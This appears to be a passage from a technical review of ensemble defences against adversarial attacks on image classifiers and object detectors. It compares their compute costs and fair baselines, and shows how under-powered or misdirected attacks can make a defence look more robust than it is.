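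In the mode that needs less computation, AdROD runs the original detector and tracks the objects it finds. If an object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the system runs the members one at a time until one of them finds it again. This takes 1.03 units when no member runs and 1.21k + 1.03 when k members do, so the reported average of 5.08 units under attack corresponds to about 3.3 members. At 13.9 frames a second, this mode meets a deadline of 100 milliseconds per frame, while the ten-member version takes about 185. The delay in starting the members weakens the defence. In the outdoor test, the patch succeeded 5.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% when all ten ran continuously.

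The frame rates don't quite agree with the stated base speed. Multiplying each rate by its overhead factor gives about 71 frames a second for the undefended detector, but Wu and colleagues report 66.9. Their figure would make the undefended detector slower than the on-demand mode at rest (68.7), which does the same work and more. The difference is only about 6%, so it doesn't change the comparison between the modes.

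Generating weights also saves memory. The generator has about 10 million parameters, while storing ten detectors of roughly 7 million each would take about 70 million.

### Ensembles against one larger network

Comparing an ensemble of five networks with a single network the size of one member favours the ensemble, because it uses more resources. The fair comparison is with a single adversarially trained network that uses as many resources as all five. Few of the ensemble papers discussed so far make this comparison, and those that come close equalise different resources.

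*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* compares a boosted pair of ResNet-20s with a single ResNet-20 at equal computation per prediction, since only one member of the pair, drawn at random, runs each time. The pair was about five points less robust than the single network, and it also needs twice the memory and a second round of training.

The evidence for margin boosting is stronger because the comparison uses roughly equal numbers of weights. Five ResNet-18s trained with margin boosting beat a single ResNet-152 by about two points under PGD. Five ResNet-18s trained together without boosting did no better than a single network, so the gain came from the training method, not from having five networks.

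Smoothing can use extra compute at prediction time to run more networks or to classify more noisy copies of each input. Horváth and colleagues calculated that, for the same prediction compute, using 50 networks raises the expected radius far more than using 50 times as many copies. But unlike extra copies, the 50 networks also need 50 times as much training and storage.

Even at equal compute, beating a badly trained baseline doesn't show that a defence can beat adversarial training done well. Sen and colleagues report that EMPIR beat PGD training on CIFAR-10, but they trained that baseline with input changes of up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual limit, and tested it at 0.1. Its accuracy under PGD attack was 8.52%, lower than the 10.69% of their undefended network.

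### What a thorough attack costs

The number of gradients an attack needs per image is the product of the numbers of steps, random draws per step, starting points and target classes. Against an ensemble, each gradient also requires a pass through every member, a factor the table leaves out.

| Attack | Calculation | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 |
| EMPIR's PGD test on ImageNet | 5 | 5 |
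| 20-step PGD | 20 | 20 |
| AutoAttack, first two attacks | 100 + 9 × 100 | 1,000 |
| AutoAttack for randomised models | 2 × 100 × 20 | 4,000 |
| Qin and colleagues' test of their largest network | 200 × 180 | 36,000 |
| Strongest PGD attack on the multi-resolution ensemble | 400 × 100 | 40,000 |

The AutoAttack figures are maximums, because the suite skips images that an earlier attack has already made the network misclassify. Testing a robust network therefore takes more compute than testing a fragile one.

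The last row comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024), the corrected version of their re-evaluation. They used up to 400 steps and up to 100 random draws per step. Their 100 test images therefore required up to 4 million forward-backward passes, two fifths of the number needed to train an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs. Testing all 10,000 images would require up to 400 million, five times as many as PGD training with seven steps. Running the defence takes far less computation than testing it, because each prediction needs only one forward pass.

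Testing on fewer images saves computation but makes the result less precise. At an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 images, three with 1,000 and one with 10,000. A test on 100 images can therefore expose a badly overstated claim, but it cannot confirm a gain of two or three points.

### How high costs make a defence look robust

Suppose a tester is limited to 1,000 forward-backward passes per image. That allows 1,000 PGD steps against a single network, but only 100 against an ensemble of ten. If the ensemble also makes random choices and the attack averages 20 draws per step, the number of steps falls to five. Five steps of 2/255 are barely enough to reach the usual perturbation limit, and they leave almost no room to correct a step in the wrong direction. The ensemble could then score much higher than the single network without being any harder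 to fool.

EMPIR's evaluation on ImageNet used only five PGD steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.1, so no pixel could move more than half the budget from its random starting value. This attack still reduced accuracy to 11.76%, whereas a 40-step attack that started at the original image reduced it only to 20.67%. The longer attack must therefore have missed many adversarial examples.

In AdROD's strongest tests, the attacker drew detectors from the generator and optimised a patch against the average of these and the undefended detector. When the attacker drew ten detectors instead of two, the patch's success rate fell from 25.7% to 15.3% against AdROD and from 62.1% to 22.2% against the undefended detector. Ten draws represent the real system better than two, so a well-optimised patch should do better against AdROD. The attack with ten draws needs more computation and had probably not converged,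 since its success rate fell even against the undefended detector. Wu and colleagues instead interpret the lower success rate against AdROD as evidence of robustness, because one patch has to fool more detectors.

More computation doesn't help much if the attack optimises the wrong objective. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered the multi-resolution ensemble's accuracy more than AutoAttack, which could use up to 4,000 gradients per image. Replacing the voting rule with an average during the attack lowered accuracy much further, with almost no extra computation. In a later variant that already averaged over 100 draws, increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only another 1.5 points. In a small test on 32 images, using enough draws was crucial, but using more than 100 brought no consistent gain.

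A tester can save a lot of computation by finding a good objective on a few images before running a long attack on many. Some attacks also include unnecessary computation. ARC, the attack on randomised ensembles, looks for each member's nearest decision boundary, which on CIFAR-100 means computing gradients for all 100 classes at every step. Dbouk and Shanbhag found that checking only four rival classes made the attack more than 14 times faster without making the results less accurate.
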